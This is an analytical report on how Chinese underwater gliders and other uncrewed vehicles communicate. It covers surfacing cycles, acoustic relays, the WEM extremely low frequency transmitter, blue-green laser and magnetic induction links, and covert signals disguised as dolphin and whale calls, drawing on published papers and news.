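China's two best-known underwater gliders are the Haiyi ("Sea Wing"), from the Shenyang Institute of Automation, and the Haiyan ("Sea Swallow"), from Tianjin University. A glider has wings and usually no propeller. To dive, it draws oil in from an external bag, which shrinks its volume and makes it denser than the surrounding water. At the bottom of the dive, it pumps the oil back out and rises. The wings turn both movements into slow forward travel. At the surface, the glider can fix its position, send its data by satellite and receive new commands before it dives again.

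This uses very little power. A Haiyan glider worked for 141 days in 2018 and covered 3,619.6 km, according to Ocean News' *China's Underwater Glider Sets Endurance Record*, averaging about 26 km a day, or a little over half a knot.

*High-resolution dataset of 2024 typhoons in the northern South China Sea* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) indicates roughly how often a glider can report. The researchers used 62 Sea Wing gliders and two other vehicles between May and December 2024. During the typhoons they studied, an operating cycle typically took about four hours and covered 2 to 4 km, and almost all cycles took less than 6.7 hours. The researchers suggest that communication failures or deep dives to avoid currents may explain why some cycles were unusually long or short.

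A four-hour gap between reports hardly matters for ocean science, but it matters a great deal for hunting submarines. The PLA Navy's Submarine Academy has developed a listening version of the Haiyan called the Dolphin, which Martinson (2022) traced through Chinese technical papers in *Gliders With Ears*, written for the US Naval War College. In January 2020, Dolphins tracked surface ships at maximum ranges of 6.5 to 14.4 km. A submarine moving at 5 metres per second covers 72 km in four hours. If a glider hears one just after diving and reports at the end of the cycle, the submarine may by then be several times the glider's maximum detection range away. In *Real-Time Detection and Communication System for Underwater Acoustic Gliders*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set out to solve the problem that a glider has to finish its current dive before it can report what it has heard.

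The glider could also break off its dive to report a possible contact. Martinson points out that the Haiyan, unusually for a glider, has a small propeller that would help it surface quickly. Climbing straight up at two knots from 800 metres would still take about 13 minutes. The propeller is noisy, and the researchers deal with such noise by switching off the listening sensor while it runs, so the glider would probably lose the contact on the way up. Software on board would also have to judge whether a faint sound was worth surfacing for. A fixed surfacing schedule avoids relying on that judgement, but reports arrive hours late.

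When the research vessel Kexue deployed 12 Haiyi gliders, the programme scientist Yu Jiancheng said that their data reached a laboratory on land in real time. Shephard Media's *Advances in Chinese ocean gliders are overhyped* objected that limited bandwidth made live transmission unlikely. The more basic obstacle is that a submerged glider has no satellite link. Yu's description is fair if he meant that the data arrived after each dive rather than at the end of the voyage.

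Surfacing also exposes the vehicle. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers gliders vulnerable because they must surface to send data to one of three processing centres. It also reports that Indonesian fishermen have regularly pulled in glider-like vehicles since 2018. One of them, found near Selayar Island south of Sulawesi, was identical to the Haiyi, according to Shephard Media's *Salvaged sea glider shows wide extent of Chinese surveillance*. The fishermen may not have caught these vehicles while they were reporting, since a broken glider can also drift at the surface. The Haiyi's manufacturer claimed that all 12 gliders sent to the eastern Indian Ocean in December 2019 came back, according to Wong's *China's latest Haiyi underwater gliders complete Indian Ocean deployment*. But a navy that watches the surface can seize a glider, as China did with an American one in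 2016, according to Ocean News' *Three Years After Capturing Navy Glider, China Reveals Boosted Glider Capacity*.

### Relays, buoys and towed antennas

A vehicle can use radio while submerged as long as its antenna is above the water. *Research Progress and Development Trend of Air-Sea Cross-domain Communication* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides the ways of communicating across the surface into direct links and relays. Most practical options for a small vehicle are relays.

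*Experimental application of gliders communication system in South China Sea* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Submarine Academy sea test that paired an underwater glider with a wave glider, a 2.6-metre solar-powered float that uses the waves to propel itself. The float communicates with the shore by satellite and with the submerged glider by sound, at 200 bit/s. It relays commands to the glider, and when the glider detects a target, it sends the target's bearing and the glider's position back to shore. The glider's modem uses only 5 milliwatts while listening for a signal, so the shore can reach it in the middle of a dive.

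In a 2024 trial in water about 1,800 metres deep, the pair exchanged messages with the glider at depths from 5 to 800 metres. The researchers conclude that the link works beyond 5 km with a success rate above 80 per cent, but their detailed results are a little less favourable. Success was around 80 per cent at almost every depth out to 3 km. It was about 70 per cent at 700 and 800 metres, and it fell with distance when the glider was shallow.

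Even so, this is a large improvement on waiting for the glider to surface. By the paper's formula, a 32-byte contact report needs three data frames, which take about two seconds to send at 200 bit/s. If one attempt in five fails, and failures are independent, a single repeat raises the chance of success to 96 per cent. The drawbacks are that a float must stay within a few kilometres of the glider, where an opponent can see it, and that the glider must make a loud sound to report.

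A vehicle can also release a buoy that floats up and transmits after the vehicle has left. This hides the vehicle's position better, but the vehicle carries few buoys, and a simple buoy cannot bring back a reply. The vehicle can instead tow an antenna on a cable, which adds drag and limits its depth and turns. Yu and colleagues list a more elaborate American demonstration from 2016. A submarine launched a large underwater vehicle, which launched two small ones, and a miniature aircraft released from a floating canister relayed messages between them and the submarine.

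How often a vehicle makes contact is partly a design choice. The Chinese "Blue Whale", built to study typhoons, can wait underwater for up to 72 hours, according to Ocean News' *New Unmanned Submersible Developed to Collect Typhoon Data and Improve Forecasting*. Without a relay, its operators could be out of satellite contact for that whole time.

### The transmitter in central China

A submerged vehicle can receive radio signals without a relay if the frequency is low enough. Producing such signals is difficult because antennas work well only when their length is a fair fraction of the wavelength, and a 76 Hz wave is almost 4,000 km long. The usual solution is to string a cable across rock that conducts poorly and ground it at both ends. The current returns deep through the rock, which makes the ground part of the antenna. The waves travel around the Earth between the surface and the ionosphere,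 the electrically charged upper atmosphere, and some of their energy leaks down into the sea.

China has built such a station, called the Wireless Electromagnetic Method (WEM). It has an east-west antenna about 80 km long and a north-south one about 60 km long, each with a 500-kilowatt transmitter, and it can use 98 frequencies between 0.1 and 300 Hz. *Key technologies study and implementation of extreme low frequency transmission system* (Liu, Zha and Rao, 2021) describes it as the world's first civilian station of its kind, for prospecting and earthquake research. Its wide choice of frequencies suits that purpose because lower ones probe deeper into the ground. The paper reports signals 10 to 20 decibels stronger than natural ones across Chinese territory and its main territorial seas.

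The site is not public. In *China antenna turns Earth into giant radio station, with signals reaching Guam*, Chen places it somewhere in the Dabie Mountains, between Hubei, Anhui and Henan provinces. He reports that receivers on the seabed, 200 metres down and 1,300 km away, picked up the signal easily, and that the engineers designed the station to maintain underwater communication over 3,000 km. A range of 1,300 km from the Dabie Mountains covers Taiwan and the northern South China Sea, and 3,000 km covers almost all of that sea. Guam, which the headline names, is about 3,600 km away, somewhat beyond the design range.

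In South China Sea tests, receivers have also picked up the station's signals 300 metres down. But detecting a steady tone is much easier than reading a message, because the receiver can average the tone over many minutes. A receiver fixed to the seabed also avoids the electrical noise of a moving vehicle's motors.

The War Zone's *China's NYC-Sized 'Earthquake Warning System' Array* argues that the station's main purpose may be sending messages to submarines, especially those that carry nuclear missiles. There is decent evidence for some naval role. The lead engineer, Zha Ming, works at the Wuhan Maritime Communication Research Institute, and the project's stated research uses include military communications. Either transmitter can also keep working if the other is damaged, although any expensive station might be designed that way.

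Chen's *China's new antenna is five times the size of New York City* reports that China finished a separate military station in 2009, and that a nuclear submarine communicated with it from deep water the following year. The navy therefore did not need WEM to start broadcasting to submarines, though it might well want a second transmitter. WEM seems more likely to me to have both military and civilian uses than to be purely civilian or only a cover for a military project.

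The American system, now closed, had the same basic design. Its station at Clam Lake, Wisconsin, broadcast to submerged submarines at 76 Hz from 1989 to 2004, according to Wikimedia Commons' *File:Ground dipole ELF antenna.svg*, and worked with a second site in Michigan. Russia's equivalent uses 82 Hz. Each system was built to send messages on a single frequency, while WEM can sweep across its whole range.

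### What a few bits can order

Liu Xinyu and colleagues put the rate of American and Russian extremely low frequency broadcasts at around 0.01 bit/s, less than one bit a minute. Even at three bits a minute, a 32-byte contact report would take almost an hour and a half, while a 200 bit/s modem sends it in a couple of seconds.

Navies that use extremely low frequency broadcasts send codes because the data rate is so low. At 0.01 bit/s, a commander can send three bits in five minutes, enough to pick one of eight orders already stored on the vehicle. A real message would also need to identify the vehicle and prove that the order is genuine. Adding 8 bits for the first and 16 for the second brings the total to 27 bits, which would take 45 minutes. With 16 bits of proof, an opponent guessing at random would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of producing a valid one.

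Within those limits, a broadcast can tell a vehicle to abandon its task, move to another area on a stored list, or surface and call by satellite. A navy could use the same method to release or recall an armed vehicle. The US Navy mostly used its system to call submarines to the surface. Altgelt's *The World's Largest "Radio" Station* describes one-way coded messages that alerted submarines to surface for a fuller message, and Liu Xinyu and colleagues compare this function to ringing a bell. A call that takes 45 minutes to send is of little use to a glider that surfaces every four hours, but it could be very useful to a vehicle that waits on the seabed for three days.

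An extremely low frequency broadcast can only send orders that were defined before launch. The vehicle cannot reply at these frequencies, because that would require a transmitter with kilometres of antenna and enormous power. The commander therefore gets no picture of the target and no confirmation that the order arrived. The decision to send the code has to rest on information from sources such as aircraft, satellites or other sensors, without data from the vehicle's own sonar.

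A vehicle that receives no code cannot tell whether there are no orders, it is too deep to receive them, or the station has been destroyed. One remedy is for the station to transmit constantly, so that the vehicle can treat a lost signal as an instruction to surface or go home.

VLF stations, which transmit at around 20 kHz, offer a compromise between data rate and depth. The best of them send 200 to 1,000 bit/s, enough for a written order, but their signals reach only about 20 metres down, so a vehicle would have to come close to the surface, though not necessarily break it. Liu Cuihai, Ma Wenjiao and Ma Xin (2015), in *An Error Control Scheme for VLF Communication System and Its Performance Simulation*, a paper from the Submarine Academy and a PLA unit, warn that noise from lightning makes it hard to send accurate tactical messages by VLF. A small vehicle can also only receive VLF signals,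 not send them.

### Smaller transmitters and receivers

The immediate problem for uncrewed vehicles is receiving the broadcasts. Submarines pick up extremely low frequencies with towed antennas more than a kilometre long, an approach that Liu Xinyu and colleagues conclude has no practical value for small platforms. Receiving antennas need not be as long as transmitting ones, and the Australian electronics magazine Silicon Chip notes that loop antennas can receive these frequencies. However, it is hard to make a small loop antenna sensitive enough.

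Zheng, Liu and colleagues at Peking University tried a superconducting magnetic sensor, which is compact but has to be kept very cold. In *HTcSQUID低频通信接收机和穿墙通信接收实验* ("An HTcSQUID low-frequency receiver and a through-wall reception experiment", 2014), they received a 99 Hz signal from a one-square-metre coil, with the sensor inside a metal shield that weakened the signal. They discuss using the method in seawater, but this was a laboratory test.

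Work on transmitters has concentrated on avoiding a dedicated antenna. A more recent Chinese paper, *基于在网输电线的深海通信用长波发射系统探究* ("Exploration on Long-Wave Transmitting System for Deep-Sea Communication"), proposes sending the signal through live power lines, with extra circuits to feed it into the line and keep it separate from the mains current. In simulation, 300 kilowatts at 210 Hz on a 110-kilovolt line produced a magnetic field on the order of a femtotesla (10⁻¹⁵ tesla) 350 km away and 100 metres deep, but the only physical test used 20 watts.

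Such a line on the coast of Fujian would cover the whole Taiwan Strait, which is about 180 km wide. The proposal's stated aim is a flexible system for military and civilian use across the national grid. A system with many possible transmitters would also be harder to destroy than one station with an 80 km antenna.

Together, the two results show that a small vehicle is still far from practical reception. The Peking sensor's own noise was below 100 femtotesla per square root of a hertz. At that upper limit, a signal of one femtotesla would only equal the noise after about 10,000 seconds of listening, or nearly three hours. A signal of five femtotesla would take about seven minutes, because the time needed falls with the square of the signal's strength. A quieter sensor would shorten the wait in the same way, but the sea, lightning and the vehicle itself would add noise to the sensor's own.

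A different approach uses Rydberg atoms, which respond strongly to electric fields because lasers have raised their outer electrons to very high energy levels. *New Paradigm for Integrated Sensing and Communication with Rydberg Atomic Receiver* (2025) presents miniature receivers of this type aboard submarines and autonomous vehicles as a long-term prospect that requires further breakthroughs. The nearer-term uses it describes are at fixed seabed stations and include better reception of very low frequency commands.

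Vehicles that could transmit at low frequencies themselves are further off. Cui, Wu and colleagues write in *Research progress of small low-frequency transmitting antenna* that conventional designs are too bulky and use too much power. An American programme has tried to shrink the transmitter by mechanically vibrating strongly magnetic or electrically charged materials, which produces radio waves directly. Liu Xinyu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that China had not yet started comparable work on miniature radio sets for underwater use.

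## Blue-green laser and magnetic induction links

Light and magnetic fields can both carry data through seawater, and the equipment for either fits on a small vehicle. Light can carry thousands of times more data per second than sound. But both kinds of link mostly reach only tens of metres.

### Why blue-green light gets through

Seawater's conductivity stops radio but hardly affects light, because the field of a light wave reverses about 600 trillion times a second, too fast for the dissolved salt ions to follow. Water molecules and dissolved or suspended material limit light instead. Water absorbs red light strongly, and dissolved plant matter absorbs violet and some blue, which leaves a window between about 450 and 550 nanometres. Blue usually travels farthest in the open ocean and green near the coast.

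Even inside the window, every metre of water removes the same fraction of the light:

$$I(Z) = I_0\,e^{-cZ}$$

Here I₀ is the starting intensity, Z is the distance in metres, and c is the attenuation coefficient, which covers both the light that water absorbs and the light that particles scatter out of the beam. The loss in decibels is 4.34 times cZ. In clear ocean water, c is about 0.15 per metre, so a beam loses 65 decibels over 100 metres, leaving about one part in three million. In coastal water, where c is about 0.4, the loss over the same distance is 174 decibels. A one-watt green laser emits about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ photons a second, and by this formula about eleven of them would cross 100 metres of coastal water. Some scattered photons would also reach the receiver, but not enough to make the link work.

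Making a laser ten times more powerful adds only about 15 metres to its range in the clear ocean and less than 6 metres near the coast.

### Thirty metres on the deep seabed

The best-documented Chinese test at sea took place at a depth of 1,650 metres. *Long-term and Real-time High-speed Underwater Wireless Optical Communications in Deep Sea* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes two optical transceivers that a team from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the Institute of Acoustics deployed in October 2022. The transceivers stood 30 metres apart on seabed platforms, and a cable from shore supplied power and a network connection. A green laser sent 125 Mbit/s one way, and a blue laser sent 6.25 Mbit/s back. At the faster rate, the 20 kilobytes of sonar data that take 200 seconds over a 50 km acoustic link would take about a thousandth of a second.

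The beam's spread reduced the received light more than the water did. The water removed about nine-tenths of the green light over 30 metres, but the beam had also widened to a spot about 55 centimetres across. The detector's opening was 8 millimetres across, so only about one part in 5,000 of the remaining light entered it.

The blue beam missed its target and hit the seabed because the platforms had landed at an angle of 45 degrees to each other and the blue laser, unlike the green one, had no motor to turn it. The other transceiver still picked up enough light scattered by the seabed and drifting particles to read the signal, though it lost 12 packets in one test. The low data rate helped. At 6.25 Mbit/s a bit lasts 160 nanoseconds, long enough for light to travel 36 metres in water, so a detour of a few metres hardly matters. At 125 Mbit/s a bit lasts only 8 nanoseconds, and light that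 takes a path 2 metres longer overlaps the next bit.

The team tested both links for an hour a day over 30 days, and fewer than one bit in 100,000 was wrong before error correction. They measured an attenuation coefficient (c) of 0.069 per metre for the blue light and 0.082 for the green in a water sample, and estimated maximum ranges of 128 and 118 metres.

A rough estimate from those figures is that, with the same equipment and perfect aim, the green link would reach about 70 metres in ocean water with a c of 0.15 and about 30 metres in coastal water with a c of 0.4.

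### Other Chinese optical tests

The Xi'an Institute of Optics and Precision Mechanics has built several prototypes for underwater optical communication. Han, Nie and colleagues (2025) report in *Research Status and Development Trends Analysis of Underwater Wireless Optical Communication* that one of them, aboard the submersible Shenhai Yongshi, sent data at 20 Mbit/s at a depth of 3,509 metres in the South China Sea.

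A second Xi'an test is more useful for judging range. The equipment sent live high-definition video across 18 metres of murky water, with a c of 0.5, while monitoring pipeline laying in rough seas. The water alone weakened the signal by 39 decibels, compared with 11 on the Beijing team's seabed link. The review converts the result to 300 metres in the clearest class of ocean water, but this is generous because it assumes a c of 0.03, less than half the value that Zhang and colleagues measured in the deep sea. In their water the equivalent is about 130 metres, and the extra spreading of the beam would shorten it further.

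Laboratory links have reached far higher speeds, but in one-metre tanks. *Robust and Active Visible-Light Integrated Photonics on Thin-Film Lithium Tantalate* (2026), by researchers from South China Normal University and Zhejiang University, describes a chip that switches green laser light very quickly. It carried 112 Gbit/s over 3 metres and 64 Gbit/s over 9 metres of clear tap water, with mirrors folding the beam back and forth inside the tank. *Optical Pin Beams* (2025), a review of beams shaped to hold together in disturbed water, describes a 5 Gbit/s link that was tested over such a short distance because the device that shaped the beam was too small for a longer test.

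Zhejiang University achieved the longest distance, sending data at 500 Mbit/s over 200 metres in 2021. Zhang and colleagues note that the test took place in a swimming pool and that the team processed the received signal afterwards rather than live. *2025年度海南省科学技术奖提名公示内容* (2026), the university's public notice of its nomination for a Hainan provincial science prize, reports later successful sea trials in the South China Sea but gives no distances or data rates for them.

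| Test | Setting | Distance | Data rate | Loss to the water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium tantalate chip, 2026 | one-metre tank, tap water | 9 m | 64 Gbit/s | not given |
| Zhejiang University, 2021 | swimming pool | 200 m | 500 Mbit/s | not given |
| Beijing seabed link, 2022 | sea, 1,650 m deep | 30 m | 125 Mbit/s | 11 dB |
| Xi'an pipeline video | sea, murky water | 18 m | not given | 39 dB |
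| Xi'an prototype on Shenhai Yongshi | sea, 3,509 m deep | not given | 20 Mbit/s | not given |

Data rates fall steeply outside the tank, and the sea tests with reported distances covered only tens of metres. Commercial modems perform similarly. *Machine Learning for Underwater Optical Wireless Communication Systems* (2026) lists two with rates of up to 10 Mbit/s, one with a range of 50 metres and the other 150 metres.

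### Aiming at something that moves

Both ends of the Beijing link stood still on the seabed, but vehicles move. If a vehicle carrying that green laser turned by one degree, the spot would shift by about half a metre at a distance of 30 metres, almost the spot's full width. A vehicle also has to know where to point its beam. The small vehicle in the Loch Ness trial surfaced 7 metres from its estimated position even with acoustic help, so it would have to sweep its beam to find a partner.

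A wider beam makes this easier but shortens the range. If the green beam were ten times as wide, spreading would weaken the signal by another 20 decibels, and the estimated range in deep water would fall from 118 metres to a little over 70. That seems a reasonable trade for a moving vehicle, and commercial wide-beam modems make it. Alternatively, a vehicle can track its partner. *Review of Key Technologies and Application Prospects for Underwater Optical Wireless Communication* (Huang, Liu and Xu, 2025) describes tracking as an effective way to keep a link stable, and divides the methods into those that form an image of the incoming light and those that do not. Moving vehicles can connect, as in a Japanese trial cited by Zhang and colleagues, where two underwater vehicles exchanged 20 Mbit/s over 120 metres at a depth of 700 metres.

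Laser links work most easily in deep water, which is clear and dark. Near the surface, sunlight enters the detector along with the signal and adds noise. *Second-Order Fade Statistics in Underwater Optical Wireless Communications* (2026) lists other problems, including air bubbles, changes in temperature and salinity, and fish schools that block the beam. The Yellow Sea and most of the East China Sea are shallow enough that a vehicle can encounter sunlight during the day and cloudy water at any time.

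### Lasers from aircraft and satellites

A laser that could reach a submerged vehicle from an aircraft or satellite would matter much more, because nothing would have to float nearby. The evidence for it is thin. Shang and colleagues list fifteen optical tests across the water surface. The longest underwater path was 21 metres of still water, in a 2017 Zhejiang University experiment that sent 5.5 Gbit/s through that and 5 metres of air. In the experiments with waves, the combined path through air and water was less than 9 metres, except in one that relied on simulation.

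Each wave bends the laser beam in a new direction, so the spot moves about below the surface. Zhang Zijin, Li Zhuo and Xing Lijuan of Xidian University propose having the receiver measure the changing channel and signal the sender to adjust its error-correcting code. They simulated this in three types of seawater. The method needs a return link, so a submerged vehicle would have to transmit upwards to keep receiving well.

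Research on satellite laser links is also still at the modelling stage. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Channel Modeling of Satellite-to-Underwater Laser Communication Links*, use formulas to calculate how atmospheric turbulence spreads the laser beam, then simulate photons travelling from the rough sea surface down through the water, where particles scatter them. They find that particles in the water weaken the link much more than turbulence in the air or the sea does, and that stronger surface wind makes little difference. If that is right, the link would work best over clear, deep water such as the South China Sea basin and worst over the continental shelf. The satellite would still need the vehicle's approximate position and a gap in the clouds.

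Sending data up from the water may be easier than sending it down, since a drone can hover just above the surface. *End-to-End Optical Propagation Modeling for Water-to-Air Channels* (Nennouche, Khalighi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a sensor 47 metres down sending 1 Mbit/s to a drone in winds of up to 13 metres per second.

One Chinese result at greater depth comes from research on detection. Chen, in *Chinese scientists develop airborne laser device that could track submarines deep underwater*, reports that a Shanghai team's device could pick up objects more than 160 metres below the surface. Detection requires light to travel down to the object and back, so a receiver at the same depth should get much more light than the aircraft does. A slow one-way message to that depth is therefore plausible in clear water, though the result doesn't show that anyone has sent one.

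None of these results shows a Chinese aircraft or satellite sending a message to a vehicle at working depth. *Review of Research Progress in Sea-Air Cross-Domain Communication Technology* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), from Tianjin University, places blue-green laser links across the surface at the prototype stage, while buoys are already on the market. The navy might not publish a successful test, though, and it is interested in the field. *Research and analysis of underwater wireless optical communication technology* (2025) lists as its first author Shi Yong, who works for the Naval Armaments Department.

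### Magnetic induction

A magnetic induction link works like a wireless phone charger. An alternating current in one coil produces a changing magnetic field, which creates a small voltage in a second coil nearby. The transmitter sends data by varying the current.

The magnetic field of an induction link falls with the cube of the distance, so the received power drops a millionfold between 10 and 100 metres. Seawater weakens the field further, with a skin depth of about 8 metres at 1 kHz but only 2.5 metres at 10 kHz. Longer range therefore requires a low frequency, which leaves little bandwidth. A 1 kHz link using a band one-tenth as wide as its frequency would have 100 Hz of bandwidth, enough for perhaps 100 bit/s.

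The magnetic field crosses 10 metres of seawater in well under a millisecond, but sound takes only 7 milliseconds, so the time saved is small. The bigger advantages are that mud, bubbles and sunlight do not affect the field, and that it produces no echoes. The coils have to face each other reasonably well, since two coils at right angles may pick up almost nothing. The usual remedy is to mount three coils at right angles to one another. Yan and Guan add that a magnetic link is hard for others to notice and can pass between water and air.

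Chinese work on magnetic induction is harder to judge than the optical tests, because measured ranges and data rates for working prototypes are scarce in the open literature. *Statistical QoS Provisioning for Underwater Magnetic Induction Communication* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Xidian University, proposes a way to adjust the coil's current so that messages do not wait too long in a queue. In simulation, it achieved higher data rates than other methods. *Through-the-Earth Magnetic Induction Communication and Networking* (2025), a survey of the wider field, cites underwater field tests with a remotely operated vehicle and a mechanical transmitter for undersea use. Mechanical transmitters often spin a permanent magnet instead of driving current through a coil. Without sea measurements, a reasonable guess is that a small vehicle's coils could reach a few tens of metres at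 most.

### Unloading data and close control

The clearest use for a fast optical link is unloading data. A vehicle that returns with 10 gigabytes of sonar recordings could transfer them in about 14 minutes at 97 Mbit/s, the usable rate the Beijing team measured on its green link. A 6 kbit/s acoustic modem would take about five months. Magnetic induction is far too slow for that job, but it suits the last few metres of docking, when a propeller may stir up mud that blocks the light.

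Light also suits vehicles that work close together. Yan and Guan describe a design for a modem that can switch between sound, light, magnetic induction and radio depending on conditions. They also describe research that uses the acoustic link to predict how well an optical one will work. Two vehicles could find each other by sound and then exchange large files by light.

Within optical range, a person on a mother ship could steer a vehicle by live video and approve each use of a weapon. But a vehicle moving away from the ship at 2 metres per second would leave a 100-metre range in 50 seconds, and the 30-metre range available in coastal water in 15 seconds. An armed vehicle that has to stay within 100 metres of its mother ship also adds little to what the ship could do itself.

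### Chains of relays

Supporters of optical links reply that the distance can be covered in several steps. A team led by Yongjin Wang at Nanjing University of Posts and Telecommunications has built a prototype that joins different links. According to Physics World's *All-optical space-air-sea communication network makes its debut*, it uses blue light under water, deep ultraviolet light to reach drones, white light for other links in air and infrared lasers for longer paths. Ethernet switches connect the links, and video entering at any point is available at all the others with little lag.

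A chain of relays along the seabed, spaced 100 metres apart, would need about 500 relays to reach a vehicle 50 km away. If each relay added a millisecond, a message would arrive in half a second, compared with 33 seconds by sound, so a working chain would restore live control. But every link would have to work. If each relay were available 99.9 per cent of the time and failures were independent, the whole chain would be up only about 61 per cent of the time. In coastal water, with 30-metre hops, the chain would need almost 1,700 relays. A one-kilometre chain with 100-metre hops would need only about ten, which seems manageable for inspecting a harbour or clearing a known minefield.

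Relays could also connect to a seabed cable, so that the data travels most of the way through fibre. Zhejiang University's prize nomination describes a method that could simplify the nodes. It triples the frequency of infrared light from a fibre, turning it into visible light for the water without first converting it to an electrical signal. The number of nodes would still be a problem, because covering a square of 100 by 100 km would take more than 200,000 of them at a radius of 118 metres each, compared with about 40 acoustic nodes.

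The most practical relay would be a surface float that communicates with the vehicle by light and with its commander by satellite, leaving only one hop under water. The Nanjing prototype's nodes are fixed, though, and Wang told Physics World that adding moving ones "will not be easy" because the beams have to stay aligned. The float would have to follow the vehicle within 100 metres, and its light link would have to work despite the bubbles and sunlight of the upper sea. A wave glider, by comparison, can communicate with an underwater glider by sound from several kilometres away. Anyone who spotted the float would also know the vehicle's position to within about 100 metres.

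## Acoustic messages disguised as whale and dolphin calls

Acoustic communication doesn't require a float within 100 metres, but sound spreads in most directions, so any opponent who is close enough can also receive the message. Encryption hides the message's content but not the fact that someone sent it. Covert communication tries to keep the opponent from noticing the transmission.

### What a transmission gives away

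An opponent with an array of hydrophones can work out the direction a sound came from. One bearing does not give the distance, but two arrays some way apart can locate the source where their bearings cross. A long message gives the opponent time to do this accurately. Sending the 20 kilobytes of sonar data over a poor 50 km link takes 27 minutes, and an opponent could follow the vehicle the whole time.

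Transmitting also drains the battery. A modem that emits 20 watts of sound at 50% efficiency draws 40 watts, 8,000 times the 5 milliwatts that the Submarine Academy's glider modem uses while listening. At that power, the 27-minute transmission uses 18 watt-hours, about as much as a smartphone battery holds.

The obvious remedy is to transmit more quietly, but this shortens the friend's range too. In open water, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so cutting it by 6 decibels, to a quarter, halves the range at which anyone can pick it up. Suppose a friend can read a message up to 10 km away and an interceptor can notice it up to 20 km away. A 6-decibel cut reduces these ranges to 5 and 10 km, and another reduces them to 2.5 and 5 km. The interceptor can still hear the signal twice as far away as the friend can read it. If the noise is the same for both, the ratio of the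 two ranges is

$$\frac{r_i}{r_f} = 10^{(S_f - S_i)/20}$$

Here S_f is the signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, that the friendly receiver needs to read the message, and S_i is the ratio the interceptor needs to notice it. The formula does not include transmitting power. In shallow water, cutting the power by 6 decibels shortens both ranges by more than half, still in equal proportion. Absorption makes things slightly worse for the sender, because the longer range then shrinks by a smaller proportion.

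The sender therefore has to change something other than power. Signal processing can let the friendly receiver work with a weaker signal, and disguise can lead the interceptor to ignore what it hears.

### Spreading a weak signal below the noise

The first approach, called low probability of detection, uses spread-spectrum signals like those of the Harbin modem that reached 100 km. The published results for that modem cover range and errors, not secrecy. The sender multiplies each bit by a long code of rapid sign changes. A receiver with the same code reverses the changes, so the signal adds up while the noise largely cancels out. This raises the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of roughly the bandwidth divided by the data rate. For a 50 bit/s message spread over 5 kHz, the factor is 100, or 20 decibels. A receiver that needs a final signal 10 decibels above the noise can therefore read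 one that arrives 10 decibels below it.

An interceptor without the code can still measure the total sound power, which in this example rises by a tenth. Averaging for longer makes the rise easier to detect. In perfectly steady noise, an interceptor as close as the friend would need only about half a second. At twice the distance, the signal is a quarter as strong and the interceptor needs 16 times as long, or 8 seconds. At ten times the distance, it needs well over an hour. A real interceptor would do worse because noise in the sea is never that steady. A passing ship or a rain shower can change it by far more than a tenth.

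*Bionic Covert Underwater Acoustic Communication Based on Time–Frequency Contour* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, Zhejiang University, 2022) also argues that passive sonar can find a weak signal by listening for long enough, and that the signal's artificial structure then exposes the sender. Sending more slowly allows a fainter signal, but at 5 bit/s a 32-byte contact report takes 51 seconds to send.

The acoustic band is also too narrow to spread a signal's energy properly, according to the South Korean paper *Machine Learning Based Biomimetic Underwater Covert Acoustic Communication Method*. The narrow band makes the code easier to find as well. Casari, Neasham and colleagues (2023) argue in *Acoustic projectors make covert bioacoustic chirplet signals discoverable* that an interceptor with modern computers could try every code.

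### Hiding data in animal calls

The second approach lets the interceptor hear the signal but disguises it as an animal call. It relies on sonar systems treating whale and dolphin calls as background noise and filtering them out. If they do, the sender does not have to reduce its transmission power.

The US Navy tried the idea first, in Project Combo. According to Hakai Magazine, the project used recorded pilot whale sounds and a code book of simple messages because the navy could not synthesize new messages as needed. The navy chose pilot whales partly because they live around the world. The magazine reports that Harbin Engineering University and Tianjin University have since published many papers on imitating dolphins and whales with modern equipment.

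Most designs use either clicks or whistles. Clicks are very short and cover a wide range of frequencies, and the sender usually encodes data in the length of the gaps between them. With 64 possible gap lengths, from 0 to 63 milliseconds, each gap carries six bits. A whistle is a tone that glides up or down for perhaps a second, and the sender can hide data by shifting small parts of the glide.

Xie and colleagues used a bottlenose dolphin whistle that falls from 11.8 to 6.5 kHz in about half a second. They cut it into segments and tried two ways of encoding data in them. One shifted the pitch of a short part of each segment and used that part's position to carry the data. The other shifted the pitch of the whole segment by an amount that carried the data. The first stayed closer to the original whistle, but the second produced fewer errors. They tested both on simulated channels and on channels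 measured in the water, and judged the disguise by how closely the altered whistle correlated with the original.

### Experiments at Harbin and Tianjin

Harbin's researchers have published the most detailed results. In November 2012 they tested a dolphin-like signal on Lianhua Lake in Heilongjiang province, using whistles to mark the start of a message and the gaps between clicks to encode it. The signal carried 37 bit/s over about 2 km, with fewer than one wrong bit in 10,000. Its range multiplied by its data rate was about 0.07 km·kbit/s, less than 1/500 of the old rule of thumb of 40 for ordinary modems. *A Comprehensive Review of Bio-Inspired Approaches to Coordination, Communication, and System Architecture* (2026) describes this kind of imitation as trading efficiency for concealment.

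*Dolphin Sounds-Inspired Covert Underwater Acoustic Communication and Micro-Modem* (Qiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to a small modem for divers and uncrewed vehicles, which plays real recorded calls from a memory card. In an indoor pool, the modem sent 27.1 bit/s over 10 metres for two hours without an error. At that rate, a 32-byte report would take a little over nine seconds, and the 20 kilobytes of sonar data would take more than an hour and a half. In a simulation of a lake channel 820 metres long, motion had little effect as long as the two ends moved at less than 0.5 metres per second relative to each other, but many vehicles travel faster than that.

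Qiao and colleagues judged the disguise by comparing spectrograms, which show a sound's frequencies over time, from before and after the signal crossed the pool. Echoes had blurred the received version, but some features of the dolphin calls survived. The researchers did not report playing the signal to a person or a classifier trained to recognise dolphins.

The same year, the group published its longest range at sea with this technique. *Biologically inspired covert underwater acoustic communication by mimicking dolphin whistles* reports sending synthetic whistles over 5.5 km with fewer than one wrong bit in 1,000. The whistles consisted of 20-millisecond pieces, so the rate could not have exceeded 50 bit/s if each piece carried one bit. Another Chinese sea trial, over 5 km, had a similar error rate. Its researchers rated the disguise with a standard program that estimates how much worse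 an altered recording sounds to people, and the program predicted almost no audible difference. This is a better test than looking at spectrograms, though it measures what a human ear would notice rather than what an interceptor's software could find.

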